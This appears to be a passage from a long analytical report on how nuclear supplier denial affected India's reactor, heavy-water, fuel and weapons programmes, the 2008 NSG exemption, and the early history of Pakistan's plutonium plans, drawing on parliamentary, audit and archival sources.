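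India would gain less from membership than the long campaign to join suggests. Its 2008 exemption already lets it import fuel and equipment for the civilian plants it has placed under safeguards. The group decides by consensus, a rule France secured in 1975 so that others could not outvote it. That rule now keeps India out, but it also makes the exemption very unlikely to be revoked.

A less public dispute, over sharing information, may matter more for how well the controls work. Reitmann finds that members have been sharing less as relations between several of them have worsened, because governments do not want to give sensitive details to countries they regard as rivals. Members have also failed to agree on giving their records of refused exports to the IAEA, which has long wanted the records to help it spot secret programmes. Members rely on these records to avoid undercutting one another.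 If they stop exchanging them, a buyer refused by one country has a better chance of finding a seller in another.

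## India's power reactors after foreign supply was cut off

India's plan to build its own power reactors was already twenty years old when most foreign suppliers withdrew after its 1974 nuclear test. Foreign companies had designed its first four power reactors, and Indian engineers have since built twenty of their own. People who argue that denial backfires cite India more often than any other country, but the cut-off had quite different effects on reactors, heavy water and fuel.

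### What India had before May 1974

Homi Bhabha presented a three-stage plan for nuclear power in 1954, and the government adopted it in 1958. India has little uranium but a great deal of thorium, which cannot fuel a reactor by itself but turns into a usable fuel, uranium-233, when it absorbs neutrons. Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment describes the stages in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India* (2024). Heavy-water reactors would first burn natural uranium and leave plutonium in their used fuel. Fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume, would then burn that plutonium, first to make more of it and later to turn thorium into uranium-233. A third type of reactor would run on uranium-233 and thorium together.

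No supplier sold the second and third stages of this plan as finished products. India had therefore committed itself to developing most of the fuel cycle at home long before anyone refused to sell to it.

India also took all the foreign help it could get. Ramana's *Nuclear Power in India* (2006) lists engineering drawings and fuel from Britain for the first research reactor, a second research reactor from Canada, and training for 1,104 Indian scientists at American facilities between 1955 and 1974. Bhabha explained why at a 1956 conference, saying that technically advanced states could accept safeguards on internationally aided projects and still "run their own parallel programs" using the experience they had gained.

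General Electric built the first power station, at Tarapur near Mumbai, and handed it over as a finished plant. For the next station, in Rajasthan, India chose a Canadian heavy-water design. Officials later told a parliamentary committee that India had preferred heavy-water reactors because they used uranium sparingly, needed no enrichment and yielded a lot of plutonium. Ease of manufacture in India was another reason from the start. Indian industry had no prospect of making the large pressure vessel that the more common light-water reactors need, whereas a heavy-water reactor holds its fuel in many small pressure tubes.

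The Indian share of the work was already rising. It was 55% for the first Rajasthan reactor and 75% for the second, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster* (2016), which reprints a history that David Martin wrote in 1996 for a Canadian anti-nuclear campaign. The next two reactors, near Madras, reached nearly 90%. The government had approved them in December 1967 and May 1971, and no foreign company had a contract to build them. Some of the last increase may be due to the embargo, since Indian firms had to make parts planners had expected to import. But the share would have reached about the same level if it had kept rising as it did between the two Rajasthan reactors.

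### Canada leaves Rajasthan

On 22 May 1974, four days after the test, Canada suspended shipments of nuclear equipment and material to India. It also told Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state company that designed the Rajasthan reactors, to stop cooperating with India. In two years of negotiation, Canada sought wider safeguards and a binding promise that its technology would not be used in explosives of any kind. India would accept inspection only at the two Rajasthan reactors. Canada formally ended nuclear cooperation on 18 May 1976.

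The first Rajasthan reactor was already running when the Canadian staff stopped work, but the second was still under construction. The second entered commercial operation in April 1981, about fourteen years after construction began, compared with nine years for the first. If it had also taken nine years, it would have opened around 1976, so a fair estimate is that Canada's withdrawal delayed it by up to five years. That includes any time lost to a shortage of heavy water, which Canada had also stopped supplying.

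Canadian supply also had problems. The first Rajasthan reactor was a copy of an Ontario plant that had not yet started up when India signed the contract. The Rajasthan reactor's end shield, a thick structure that closes off the core, cracked, and the operator had to cut the rated output from 200 MW to 100 MW. The reactor has not run since 2004. The second reactor, which India finished without Canada, is still in service.

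*Nuclear Power Generation* (2002), a report to India's parliament by the Standing Committee on Energy, gives the dates for most of the early stations. The table's dates for Tarapur 4, the first reactor of a larger Indian design, come from *Nuclear Power in India* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group.

| Reactor | Who built it | Start | Commercial operation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
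| Tarapur 1 and 2 | General Electric | 1964 | 1969 | 5 |
| Rajasthan 1 | India with Canada | 1964 | 1973 | 9 |
| Rajasthan 2 | India, with Canada until 1974 | 1967 | 1981 | 14 |
| Madras 1 and 2 | India | 1967, 1971 | 1984, 1986 | 16, 15 |
| Narora 1 and 2 | India | 1974 | 1991, 1992 | about 17, 18 |
| Kakrapar 1 and 2 | India | 1981 | 1993, 1995 | 12, 14 |
| Tarapur 4 | India | 1998 | 2005 | 7 |

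The times for Madras, Narora and Kakrapar run from financial approval, while those for the other reactors run from the start of work on site, which makes the other times look shorter by perhaps a year or more. Even so, the reactors India was building or starting when its suppliers left took far longer than those before them.

When the committee asked why nuclear power had grown so slowly, the Department of Atomic Energy, which runs the programme, replied that it had had to develop designs, tools and manufacturing methods at home under international controls. It also blamed a shortage of money in the 1992–97 plan period. Narora was a special case because its engineers redesigned the plant to keep up with international safety standards instead of simply copying Madras. Their changes included a double containment building, and later stations used the Narora design as their model. India would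 have had to make or buy these changes even without the embargo.

Construction sped up considerably after Narora. Tarapur 4, whose 540 MW capacity is more than twice that of its predecessors, achieved criticality, the first self-sustaining chain reaction, five years after the first concrete and seven months ahead of schedule. Engineers also learned to bring finished reactors into service faster. The time from the pressure test of the cooling system to commercial operation fell from 854 days at Kakrapar 2 in 1995 to 161 days at Rajasthan 4 in 2000. These improvements came while most foreign suppliers still refused to sell to India. They are the best evidence in the Indian record that people denied a technology can learn by building it, though the learning took about a quarter of a century.

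India's more recent reactors have been late even without an embargo. The four newest are an Indian 700 MW design, and the operator expected all of them by 2017. The first, Kakrapar 3, reached criticality in July 2020 and the last, Rajasthan 8, on 30 November 2026. Foreign-supplied reactors have been delayed too. Russia designed and equipped two 1,000 MW reactors at Kudankulam, in the far south, where construction began in 2002. The first entered commercial operation at the end of 2014, six years behind schedule, after late documents, local protests and turbine repairs. It would therefore be wrong to assume that India would always have matched Tarapur's five years with imports.

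### Heavy water

Well before 1974, suppliers had refused to help India make the heavy water that its reactor programme needed in large amounts. The United States and Canada had big plants that concentrated deuterium using hydrogen sulphide, a very corrosive gas. India asked for a joint venture in the 1960s, but nobody would agree because the technology was sensitive. Indian scientists therefore developed the process themselves and designed a plant at Kota, beside the Rajasthan reactors.

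Heavy water looks like a clear case of denial leading to substitution, but the substitution was slow. Indira Gandhi, then prime minister, told parliament in August 1980 that the Kota heavy-water plant was still "being set up", according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1980). India had not waited for Kota, and ordered two other plants when a French consortium, Gelpra, offered a different process and French credit in about 1970. The process extracts deuterium from the gas that fertiliser factories use to make ammonia, and India had many such factories.

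One of the two was at Tuticorin, in Tamil Nadu. The government approved it in September 1971 for completion in January 1975, and it opened in July 1978, 42½ months late. The dates invite the conclusion that the embargo was responsible. The Public Accounts Committee's *Heavy Water Plant, Tuticorin* (1989), the work of a parliamentary committee that checks government spending, allows a test of that, because the department had to account for the delay month by month:

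- Civil works accounted for 24 months, structural steelwork for 8, the erection of equipment for 5 and commissioning for 5½.
- The planners had allowed for a plot of 100 by 100 metres and then found that they needed 200 by 240, on a different part of the fertiliser company's land.
- The Indian steel company did not make some of the heavy sections in the drawings, so engineers had to redraw them.
- A railway strike held up steel parts, and others got mixed up when workers moved them between trains of different gauges.
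- Commissioning took ten months instead of two and a half because the power supply and the fertiliser factory kept failing.

The department did not attribute any of the 42½ months to a foreign embargo, although blaming one would have been convenient. A state-owned Indian firm had agreed to make fourteen pieces of equipment by late 1973 but had not started, partly because it had trouble importing special steel, apparently because of India's own import rules. The department instead ordered seven of the pieces from Gelpra and seven from a Japanese company. Both foreign suppliers shipped on schedule, in August and September 1974, three to four months after the nuclear test.

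Foreign-currency spending on the Tuticorin plant rose from a planned 70 million rupees to 194 million, about half the plant's cost. The department's secretary attributed the increase to "disappointments on local supplies". The committee's account mostly describes imports replacing planned domestic production that had failed.

The embargo raised costs. The department aimed to keep up to five years' worth of imported spare parts, compared with two years' worth of Indian ones, because a country might "supply something today" and stop tomorrow, as the secretary put it. By April 1988 the Tuticorin store held parts worth 53 million rupees.

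The plant was designed to produce 71.3 tonnes a year but averaged only 20.6% of that over its first eight years. Part of the shortfall arose because the fertiliser factory's gas contained less deuterium than the French pilot plant's had, a difference that neither the department nor the factory had foreseen. Power cuts and breakdowns caused the rest. After each stoppage, the plant had to run continuously for 17 or 18 days before it yielded any reactor-grade heavy water. Government auditors put the actual cost at 13,800 rupees a kilogram. In 1971, when imported heavy water cost 670 rupees a kilogram, the department had expected the plant's to cost 500. General inflation explains only part of the increase.

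These figures bear on a long argument over whether India secretly bought heavy water abroad. The department estimated that 10,000 MW of reactors would need 13,000 tonnes of heavy water, or nearly 290 tonnes for a 220 MW reactor. At its average rate, the Tuticorin plant would have taken almost twenty years to produce enough for one such reactor. India had other plants, but the French-designed one at Baroda opened only in 1980 and also ran well below capacity. The department kept production figures secret.

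In the 1970s India openly bought heavy water for the Rajasthan reactors from the Soviet Union, which required safeguards in return. In 1986 Gary Milhollin, an American specialist in nuclear exports, argued that Indian plants could not have made enough heavy water for the Madras reactors and a new research reactor, and that secret imports must have supplied the rest. Norwegian investigators later concluded that a West German dealer, Alfred Hempel, had diverted a 1983 shipment of Norwegian heavy water to India. Indian officials denied any secret imports. If Milhollin was right, the Madras reactors, the first power reactors India built without a foreign partner, started up partly on foreign heavy water and without the inspections that an open purchase would have brought.

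### Fuel for Tarapur, and for everything else

Tarapur was the only Indian power station that needed enriched uranium, and the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply it for thirty years. The 1978 American law made further shipments conditional on full-scope safeguards, which India refused, regarding the new condition as a breach of contract. In 1980 the American regulator declined to license two more shipments. President Carter overruled it, and the Senate let his decision stand by two votes. But the two governments could not agree on later supplies, and in 1982 they settled on France as the replacement supplier.

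China replaced France as Tarapur's fuel supplier in the 1990s, and Russia took over in 2001, according to the World Nuclear Association. Russia declined to send more fuel in late 2004, out of deference to the NSG, but resumed supply in 2006. The Indian government had told parliament in 1980 that it was preparing to keep Tarapur running without imports, and India later learned to enrich uranium, but Tarapur has relied on foreign uranium throughout. American denial led to a change of supplier, which the United States helped arrange.

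The station has outlasted all these arrangements. Both units came back on line in the first half of 2026 or shortly before, after six years of refurbishment, and they are the world's oldest operating reactors, according to IANS's *World's oldest operating nuclear units reconnects to India's grid* (2026).

By 2006, Indian mines were not producing enough natural uranium for the country's heavy-water reactors. For decades, this domestic supply had seemed to protect the reactors from an embargo. Ramana estimated that India's reactors, including those that made plutonium for weapons, needed about 475 tonnes a year, while the mines produced less than 300. An Indian official told the BBC that the country had fuel only until the end of that year and that "we were desperate". A new reactor at Kaiga, on the west coast, started about 30 months late for lack of uranium.

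Both denial and domestic failure contributed to this shortage. The department had not opened enough mines, partly because of strong local opposition. Most countries with reactors and too little ore buy uranium, but India could not buy it for reactors outside safeguards. Engineers could learn to make pumps and pressure tubes, but that skill could not make up for a lack of ore. Denial of an ordinary raw material thus did serious damage three decades after the test, when India had largely mastered reactor technology.

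### Eight thousand megawatts

Bhabha forecast in 1954 that India would have 8,000 MW of nuclear power by 1980, and in 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission predicted 43,500 MW by 2000. Actual capacity, according to Ramana, was about 600 MW in 1979–80, 950 MW in 1987 and 2,720 MW in 2000. Tellis puts it at 7,425 MW in 2024, which supplied about 3% of the country's electricity. The Russian reactors at Kudankulam provided more than a quarter of that capacity.

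The embargo cannot explain most of the shortfall against the 1980 target, although it is the usual defence. In May 1974 India had Tarapur and one Rajasthan reactor in operation, and a second Rajasthan reactor and two at Madras still to come. Together these were originally rated at about 1,300 MW, so even if all of them had opened by 1980, India would have had only a sixth of what Bhabha promised. A large station approved in 1974 was unlikely to be ready in time to change that. Denial may account for much of the gap between 600 and 1,300 MW. The rest of the shortfall was already certain before the test, because the government had not ordered the reactors needed to meet the target.

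Load factor measures how well reactors run, which capacity does not. It is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. India's load factor was among the lowest in the world until the mid-1990s, which the World Nuclear Association attributes to technical isolation. It rose from 60% in 1995 to 85% in 2001–02, still under the embargo, so operators had evidently learned to run the plants well. It fell to 40% in 2008 because of the uranium shortage.

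According to World Nuclear News, Rajasthan 8 should enter commercial service by March 2027, bringing the fleet to 25 reactors and 9,480 MW. India has passed Bhabha's figure, more than forty years late. Its largest home-designed reactors have grown from 220 to 540 to 700 MW. This is an engineering achievement, although many countries were building 1,000 MW units by the 1980s.

### The breeder

The second stage of Bhabha's plan began only this year. On 6 April 2026, a 500 MW fast breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, near the Madras reactors, reached criticality, as the government announced in the Press Information Bureau's *Indigenously built 500 MWe fast breeder reactor attains first criticality* (2026). Construction had started in 2004, and operation was planned for 2010. The cost has more than doubled, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor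 reaches criticality* (2026).

Its small predecessor, a test reactor at the same site, was also late. Work began in 1971 and was due to finish in 1976, but the reactor did not reach criticality until October 1985. Two years later, a fuel-handling error damaged parts inside the reactor, and repairs took two years.

The breeder is weak evidence on whether denial spurred or slowed India's own reactor development. Its liquid sodium coolant burns in air and reacts violently with water, and most countries that tried the technology gave it up. Even a willing supplier could not have sold India a proven commercial model. The breeder was already part of the 1954 plan, so the embargo did not cause it. Most of the delay at the 500 MW plant came after 2008, when much foreign nuclear trade had reopened.

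### Who is right about self-reliance

Chidambaram, quoted in The Tribune, said the restrictions put India on the path to making things itself. His view helps explain how thorough the effort became, but not why India began it. At Tuticorin, officials cancelled an overdue order with an Indian supplier and bought the item abroad. Without the embargo, they would probably have done this more often, and fewer Indian firms would have learned to make reactor parts. The Department of Atomic Energy describes self-reliance as a strategy it adopted through long-range planning, which fits the record before 1974 better.

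Tellis points out that the programme's admirers cannot say it was always self-reliant if, as the official account holds, losing foreign technology delayed it for decades. He is right, but a country can become self-reliant after losing foreign help, and Tellis himself credits Indian engineers with hard-won successes after 1974. He attributes the small output mostly to domestic causes. Governments paid generously for research but hesitated to pay for reactors, whose electricity cost more than the alternatives. The operator borrowed to cover the shortfall, and the interest often exceeded the cost of the components. It also built reactors singly or in small batches, without one standard design, so suppliers never got the savings of a long production run.

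Ramana, a physicist and a firm opponent of nuclear power in India, is harsher. He argues that sanctions gave the department an excuse for every failure and made its routine work look heroic. He also notes that Indian projects went on buying some foreign components and hiring a few foreign consultants despite the embargo. His argument explains well why the claim of self-reliance became so popular and why the department's explanations need checking against other records. It explains the engineering less well, because an organisation that only made excuses would not have raised its load factor by 25 points in six or seven years.

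A. Gopalakrishnan, who once headed India's nuclear safety regulator, has expressed both of the two views. His article *Evolution of the Indian Nuclear Power Program* (2002) describes how India successfully countered the sanctions. When he left the regulator in 1996, he had said that the country had the ability to fix its ageing plants but that the department had "uniquely failed" to organise it.

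South Korea, which kept its foreign suppliers, is a rough comparison. It opened its first power reactor, an American one, in 1978, nine years after Tarapur. In 1983, some months before the first Madras reactor entered service, it opened a Canadian heavy-water reactor about three times as large, which had taken less than six years to build. By 2000 South Korea had sixteen reactors and was building its own design with technology licensed from an American company. It later developed that design further and exported it. Korea was growing faster than India and had joined the NPT, so the comparison exaggerates what India lost. Still, Korea's record makes it hard to argue that a country must be refused reactors before it can learn to build them.

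When India could buy abroad again, it imported uranium almost immediately, and the reactors that used it returned to full output. It has been much slower to import reactors. Russia has continued to build at Kudankulam, but price, financing and an Indian law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident have held up French and American projects, which have been under discussion for well over a decade. M. R. Srinivasan, a former head of the Department of Atomic Energy, thought French reactors too expensive for Indian consumers. Even with willing suppliers, therefore, India might have bought fewer reactors in the 1980s and 1990s than its planners hoped, and it may have lost more electricity from the lack of foreign uranium than from the lack of foreign reactors.

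## India's weapons material and the 2008 exemption

Suppliers cut India off to keep it from making nuclear weapons, and the harm to its power stations was a side effect. India did not test again until May 1998, when it set off five devices and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Most of the twenty-four-year gap between tests has explanations other than the embargo.

### Plutonium outside inspection

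By 1974 India already had what it needed to produce plutonium. The Canadian research reactor that made the plutonium for the first test kept running after Canada withdrew. *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test* (Hafeez, 2024) recounts that the plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel opened in 1964 and used a design India had bought from an American firm. Indian engineers later built more reprocessing plants and a second, larger research reactor, which started up in 1985. The used fuel from India's home-built power reactors also contained plutonium.

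None of these plants had to admit inspectors, because India was outside the NPT and no supplier had made inspection a condition of sale. At the Rajasthan power station, the two reactors that began as a joint project with Canada were under safeguards. India built reactors 3 and 4 alone on the same site, and they stayed outside safeguards until 2010. If Canada had stayed and sold India the later reactors, inspectors would have covered those too. For power reactors, denial probably left more plutonium uninspected than continued trade would have.

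India wanted the plants that made material for its weapons to be free of inspection. By the mid-1970s hardly any supplier would have sold plants on those terms, so India would have had to build them itself with or without the embargo. Suppliers could still slow the work by withholding parts and heavy water, although India apparently got some heavy water through a West German dealer.

### Why twenty-four years passed

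The best evidence on the years around India's first nuclear test comes from the papers of D. P. Dhar and P. N. Haksar, two of Indira Gandhi's closest advisers. Joshi (2015), in *The Imagined Arsenal*, used them to examine whether India was preparing a nuclear force in 1973–76 and found little sign that it was.

China had tested a bomb in 1964 and was the obvious nuclear threat to India, but in May 1973 a defence planning committee under Dhar ruled out a Chinese nuclear attack. In June 1974, a few weeks after India's own test, the chiefs of the armed forces submitted a new threat assessment that did not mention the test.

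Inflation was near 30% and the armed forces wanted more money. In December 1974 India's finance ministry argued that Pakistan would now have to reckon with an Indian bomb. The defence ministry replied that India had no such weapon and no means of delivering one. It told a cabinet committee that the 1974 nuclear explosion "plays no part whatsoever in our defense preparedness".

Both ministries were fighting over a budget, so their strategic opinions are weak evidence on their own. Joshi therefore looked at what India was building and buying. Until at least May 1976, its missile plans did not include a ballistic missile that could carry a nuclear weapon. The air force had turned down Soviet Tu-22 bombers, which were designed for nuclear bombs, and it considered its ageing Canberra bombers too slow for well-defended targets. In 1978 India bought Anglo-French Jaguars for conventional missions.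 When weapons engineers tried them out for nuclear use a few years later, the aircraft had too little ground clearance for the bomb's container.

Foreign suppliers had sold or offered India all of these aircraft. The nuclear embargo did not cover bombers, so it cannot explain why India lacked a suitable one.

Money was also short for the bomb itself. *Perceptions and purpose of the bomb* (Joshi, 2021) cites a British diplomatic report from October 1975 on Haksar, who by then ran the Planning Commission. According to the report, Haksar had refused to give the nuclear scientists enough money for another test and did not think India could afford "a programme of bangs".

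This evidence is incomplete because Indira Gandhi made the decisions and no record of her thinking about the test is available. Two ministries that she did not inform are also poor sources on a secret programme. Hafeez, who works at a research institute in Islamabad, sees one continuous weapons effort behind a peaceful cover. He points out that Raja Ramanna, who led the 1974 team, admitted in 1997 that the test had been a weapons test. But scientists can design a bomb without the government having any plan to deploy it, and a plan that depended on the air force's aircraft would have been hard to hide from the air force. Joshi therefore makes a stronger case about what India prepared than about what its leaders ultimately wanted.

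Joshi dates the first serious consideration of an operational weapon to 1982–83, when Pakistan's programme was succeeding. Technical and organisational limits mattered more from then on. He cites the political scientist Gaurav Kampani, who found that India had weapons by 1989–90 but could not deliver them reliably until the mid-1990s. Much of that time went into adapting Mirage fighters, which India had bought from France in the 1980s without working out how they would carry a nuclear bomb. Kampani mainly blames secrecy for the delay, because it separated people who needed to work together. Denial may also have contributed, since a company that sells a fighter would not normally help convert it to carry a nuclear bomb.

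India's project to build a reactor for a nuclear submarine shows that at least some of its isolation was its own choice rather than the result of denial. When officials met to approve the project in January 1976, Ramanna told them to expect no help from any foreign government. Yet the Soviet premier had offered cooperation in atomic energy in September 1974, four months after the test. The navy wanted Soviet help with the submarine's design, but the atomic energy department wanted no foreign help with the reactor.

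Outside pressure had its most visible effect in December 1995, when American satellites spotted preparations for a test and Washington pressed the government of Narasimha Rao to call it off. Hafeez also attributes a second abandoned attempt, in May 1996, to American pressure, but the government then in office fell after thirteen days and had little time to test. If American pressure was decisive in 1995, it delayed the tests by about two and a half years. But this was diplomatic pressure rather than a refusal to sell nuclear goods.

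Political choice thus explains most of the delay in the first decade, and slow engineering and bad coordination explain much of it in the second. The embargo may have slowed the weapons programme somewhat and made it more expensive, but nothing in this record suggests that it was the main cause of delay, or that it sped up work on the bomb. Indian leaders in the early 1980s were responding to Pakistan's progress.

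### The terms of 2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to reopen civil nuclear trade. Doing so required the Nuclear Suppliers Group to change its rules, because India still refused full-scope safeguards. After three days of talks in Vienna, the group's members adopted an American-drafted statement by consensus on 6 September 2008, according to the *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

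India promised to separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civil ones under IAEA inspection, keep its export rules in line with those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and continue its voluntary halt to testing. In return, the group's statement allowed members to sell trigger-list items to the "safeguarded Indian civil nuclear program". Members must tell one another about these transfers, and each government may keep a stricter policy. The statement does not directly mention what would happen after another Indian test, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out. Singh welcomed the end of "the technology denial regime" in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008).

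India decided which plants counted as civil. Six imported or jointly built power reactors, at Tarapur, Rajasthan and Kudankulam, were already subject to inspection. According to the World Nuclear Association, India agreed to add eight home-built reactors to the inspected list between 2008 and 2014. It kept eight other power reactors off the list, along with the fast breeder at Kalpakkam and the plants that serve the weapons programme.

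Two of the eight reactors, Rajasthan 5 and 6, started up only after the exemption. India had run the other six without inspection for years, then accepted inspectors once it could get fuel in exchange. It evidently did not need those six for weapons. They had stayed closed to inspectors largely because the suppliers refused to trade and so had nothing to offer India for opening them.

### What imported uranium changed

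The exemption allows a rough test of how much denial had limited India's reactors. Their load factors rose once uranium imports began, as would be expected if a lack of foreign uranium had been holding them back.

| Year (April to March) | Load factor | Reactors covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 80% | Heavy-water reactors |
| 2007–08 | 50% | Heavy-water reactors |
| 2008–09 | 50% | All |
| 2009–10 | 61% | All |
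| 2013–14 (part of year) | 80% | All |
| 2020–21 | 81% | All |
| 2024–25 | 87% | All |

The first two figures are from *Performance Audit on Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008), by the state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India. The next three are from *PLF of Nuclear Power Generation* (2010) and *Nuclear Power Generation in the Country* (2013), which are government replies to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. The last two are from *Nuclear Power Corporation of India Limited (NPCIL)* (2025), a report by parliament's Committee on Public Undertakings.

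The reactors that stayed on domestic fuel serve as a rough control group for judging whether imports caused the rise. Only inspected reactors could use imported uranium, and the rest still depended on Indian mines. Based on output figures the government gave the Lok Sabha for 2012–13, the seven working heavy-water reactors on imported fuel ran at 92.5% of capacity, and the ten on domestic fuel at 76%. Some of the seven were new or freshly refurbished, so fuel may not explain the whole difference. It probably explains most of it, because the government said it was running the other ten at reduced power to match the fuel supply.

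The average load factor of those ten reactors also rose, from about 55% in 2009–10 to 67% in 2011–12, calculated from the reactor-by-reactor figures in the Lok Sabha's *Capacity of Atomic Plants* (2012). The government credited new mines and processing plants. But four reactors at Rajasthan and Kakrapar had also come under safeguards in 2010–11 and stopped using Indian uranium. This left more for the ten, so imports helped them even though they could not use imported fuel.

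Repairs also affected the figures. Operators had shut several reactors for long refurbishments, and four of India's seventeen were out of service in the second half of 2008, according to another reply to the Lok Sabha. Their return would have raised the average in any case. The effect was perhaps smaller than it looks, because a reactor shut for repairs leaves its fuel for others to use.

It is hard to say how much of the shortage the embargo caused. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India put the lost output at 21.8 billion kilowatt-hours, more than the heavy-water reactors had generated in 2002–03, and blamed the atomic energy department's planning. The department had won approval for four new reactors knowing that there would not be enough fuel for them, and had not made this clear to the cabinet. Three of the better ore deposits remained unopened after long delays. In March 2007,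 during the shortage, more than 93,000 tonnes of mined uranium ore sat unprocessed because the mills could not keep up with the mines. The auditors considered this a failure the department could have prevented.

They were right about the mismanagement, and later events support them. By 2017 the reactors on domestic fuel were running close to full capacity, and the Government of India (2023) told parliament that Indian mines now met these reactors' needs. But because India could not import uranium to cover the earlier shortfall, an ordinary planning failure reduced its nuclear output by up to half. Heavy-water reactors ran at 80% of capacity in 2002–03 on Indian uranium alone, so the ban on fuel did most of its damage in the following six or seven years, when the fleet needed more uranium than the mines produced.

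India has since accepted the dependence that its founders wanted to avoid. The Committee on Public Undertakings lists "huge dependency on imported uranium" among the risks facing the state company that runs the reactors. News Arena India (2026) reported in August that the planned heavy-water fleet would need about 5,400 tonnes of uranium oxide a year, and that domestic production covers about 30% of that amount.

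### The reactors that did not arrive

India obtained fuel quickly after the exemption, but not reactors. In early 2009 the Indian operator signed agreements with Areva of France and two American-based suppliers, GE Hitachi and Westinghouse. None of the three projects has reached construction. Russia is the only foreign supplier that has continued to build reactors in India, at Kudankulam, under a 1988 agreement. The government once aimed for 63,000 MW of nuclear capacity by 2032, but in 2018 it cut its forecast to about 22,500 MW by 2031.

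The main legal obstacle was a 2010 Indian law on liability for nuclear accidents. Under the international conventions, the operator of a plant pays for an accident and its suppliers are almost entirely protected. The Indian law let the operator recover money from a supplier whose equipment was defective. Parliament had reason to want this because a gas leak from an American-owned pesticide plant at Bhopal had killed thousands of people in 1984, and many Indians thought the company had paid too little. The law exposed reactor vendors to a risk they could not easily insure. In 2015 GE Hitachi said it would not invest in India until the law matched those of other countries.

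India's own law slowed home-built reactors as well as imported ones. The World Nuclear Association reports that Indian firms hesitated to supply the four newest home-designed reactors without protection from claims, which contributed to the reactors' delays.

Price was also a problem. The approved cost of the third and fourth Russian reactors at Kudankulam was 397 billion rupees, almost twice as much per megawatt as an established Indian design and more than double the cost of the first pair. The Association attributes the increase to the liability question. Local opposition forced planners to move a Westinghouse project from Gujarat to Andhra Pradesh, and protests in West Bengal put a planned Russian station there in doubt. No plant of GE Hitachi's design was operating anywhere, and in 2016 India decided not to buy a design without a working example. In 2017 the cabinet approved ten more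 reactors of India's own 700 MW type.

This experience shows that access to foreign technology was not enough to get foreign reactors built. It is weaker evidence about the embargo years, because the liability law did not exist in the 1980s and Indian engineers had a cheaper reactor by 2009. They had developed that reactor partly because they could not import one.

### Two changes in 2025

Some American restrictions outlasted the exemption by more than sixteen years. On 15 January 2025 the US Commerce Department removed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the Indira Gandhi atomic research centre and Indian Rare Earths from the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) gives energy research and supplies of critical minerals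 as the reasons. The same notice added eleven Chinese organisations, ten of them for advanced AI research that the department linked to China's military. Washington's relations with each government had at least as much to do with these changes as the technology did.

In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the liability law and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, which had kept nuclear power under state control. Private companies can now build, own and operate reactors. The government wants 100,000 MW of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than ten times the present level. It is too early to tell whether Western vendors will return. In 2026 the World Nuclear Association still described the Westinghouse project as delayed indefinitely.

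### Reward or bargain

Critics of the exemption object that India got the benefits of the NPT without joining it. In 2008, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom called the decision a violation of the treaty and condemned the "strong-arm pressure" the United States had put on six reluctant governments. Hafeez argues that such selective exceptions weaken the whole system of controls.

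The critics' legal argument, that the exemption broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is weaker than their political one. The treaty requires safeguards on what a supplier exports, and so does the exemption. But in 1995 the treaty's members made a political commitment that new supply contracts should depend on full-scope safeguards. The suppliers set that principle aside for India, which had tested five nuclear devices ten years earlier, while members of the treaty had given up weapons for the same access to trade.

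Another objection is that imported fuel for civil reactors frees Indian uranium for bombs. That is true in principle, and India does not publish how much uranium its weapons programme uses. But the load factors of the uninspected reactors rose as other reactors switched to foreign fuel, so much of the freed uranium seems to have gone to power stations, at least for the first few years.

Defenders of the exemption can point to the eight additional reactors under inspection, and any reactor India imports will also be inspected. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, also argues that India deserved credit for its "impeccable" record of not spreading nuclear technology. The exemption did increase inspection, but it does not restrict the weapons programme, because India chose which plants to open and excluded the ones it wanted for military use. Thirty-four years of technology denial had not opened those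 plants to inspection either.

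## Pakistan: from a cancelled French plant to centrifuges

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's leader, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons in 1972, soon after his country lost a war to India and two years before India's first nuclear test. Pakistan had far less to build on than India. A Canadian company had designed and built Pakistan's only power reactor, at Karachi, and almost all the manufactured equipment came from abroad. In August 1974 American intelligence thought Pakistan could not have a weapon before 1980, and then only with "extensive foreign assistance", according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). Pakistan got that assistance, largely through theft and by buying industrial goods that the suppliers' rules did not yet cover.

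### The French contract

Bhutto first tried to obtain plutonium. In 1973 Pakistan began negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant at Chashma, which could have separated plutonium from the Karachi reactor's used fuel. France handed over the plans on 18 March 1976. *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 18 March 1976* (IAEA, 1976) covers both the plant and the technical information that came with it.

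US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had written to Paris about the sale. The French foreign minister replied on 16 March that the sale was consistent with the principles the suppliers had worked out in London, according to the summary of the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). His argument was reasonable because the London guidelines asked for restraint in such sales but did not forbid them.

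President Ford's letter objecting to the plant reached Bhutto at almost the same time as the plans for it. In early 1977 the American ambassador, Byroade, admitted in *Telegram From the Embassy in Pakistan to the Department of State* that Washington was "imposing new and tougher standards retroactively". Washington's main leverage was the A-7 attack aircraft, which Pakistan badly wanted. A White House staff memo, *Kissinger's Interim Decisions Regarding Pakistan's Nuclear Acquisition* (Elliott and Oakley, 1976), describes a proposal to refuse all military aid until Pakistan cancelled the plant, and to offer it a share in a future multinational plant in Iran instead.

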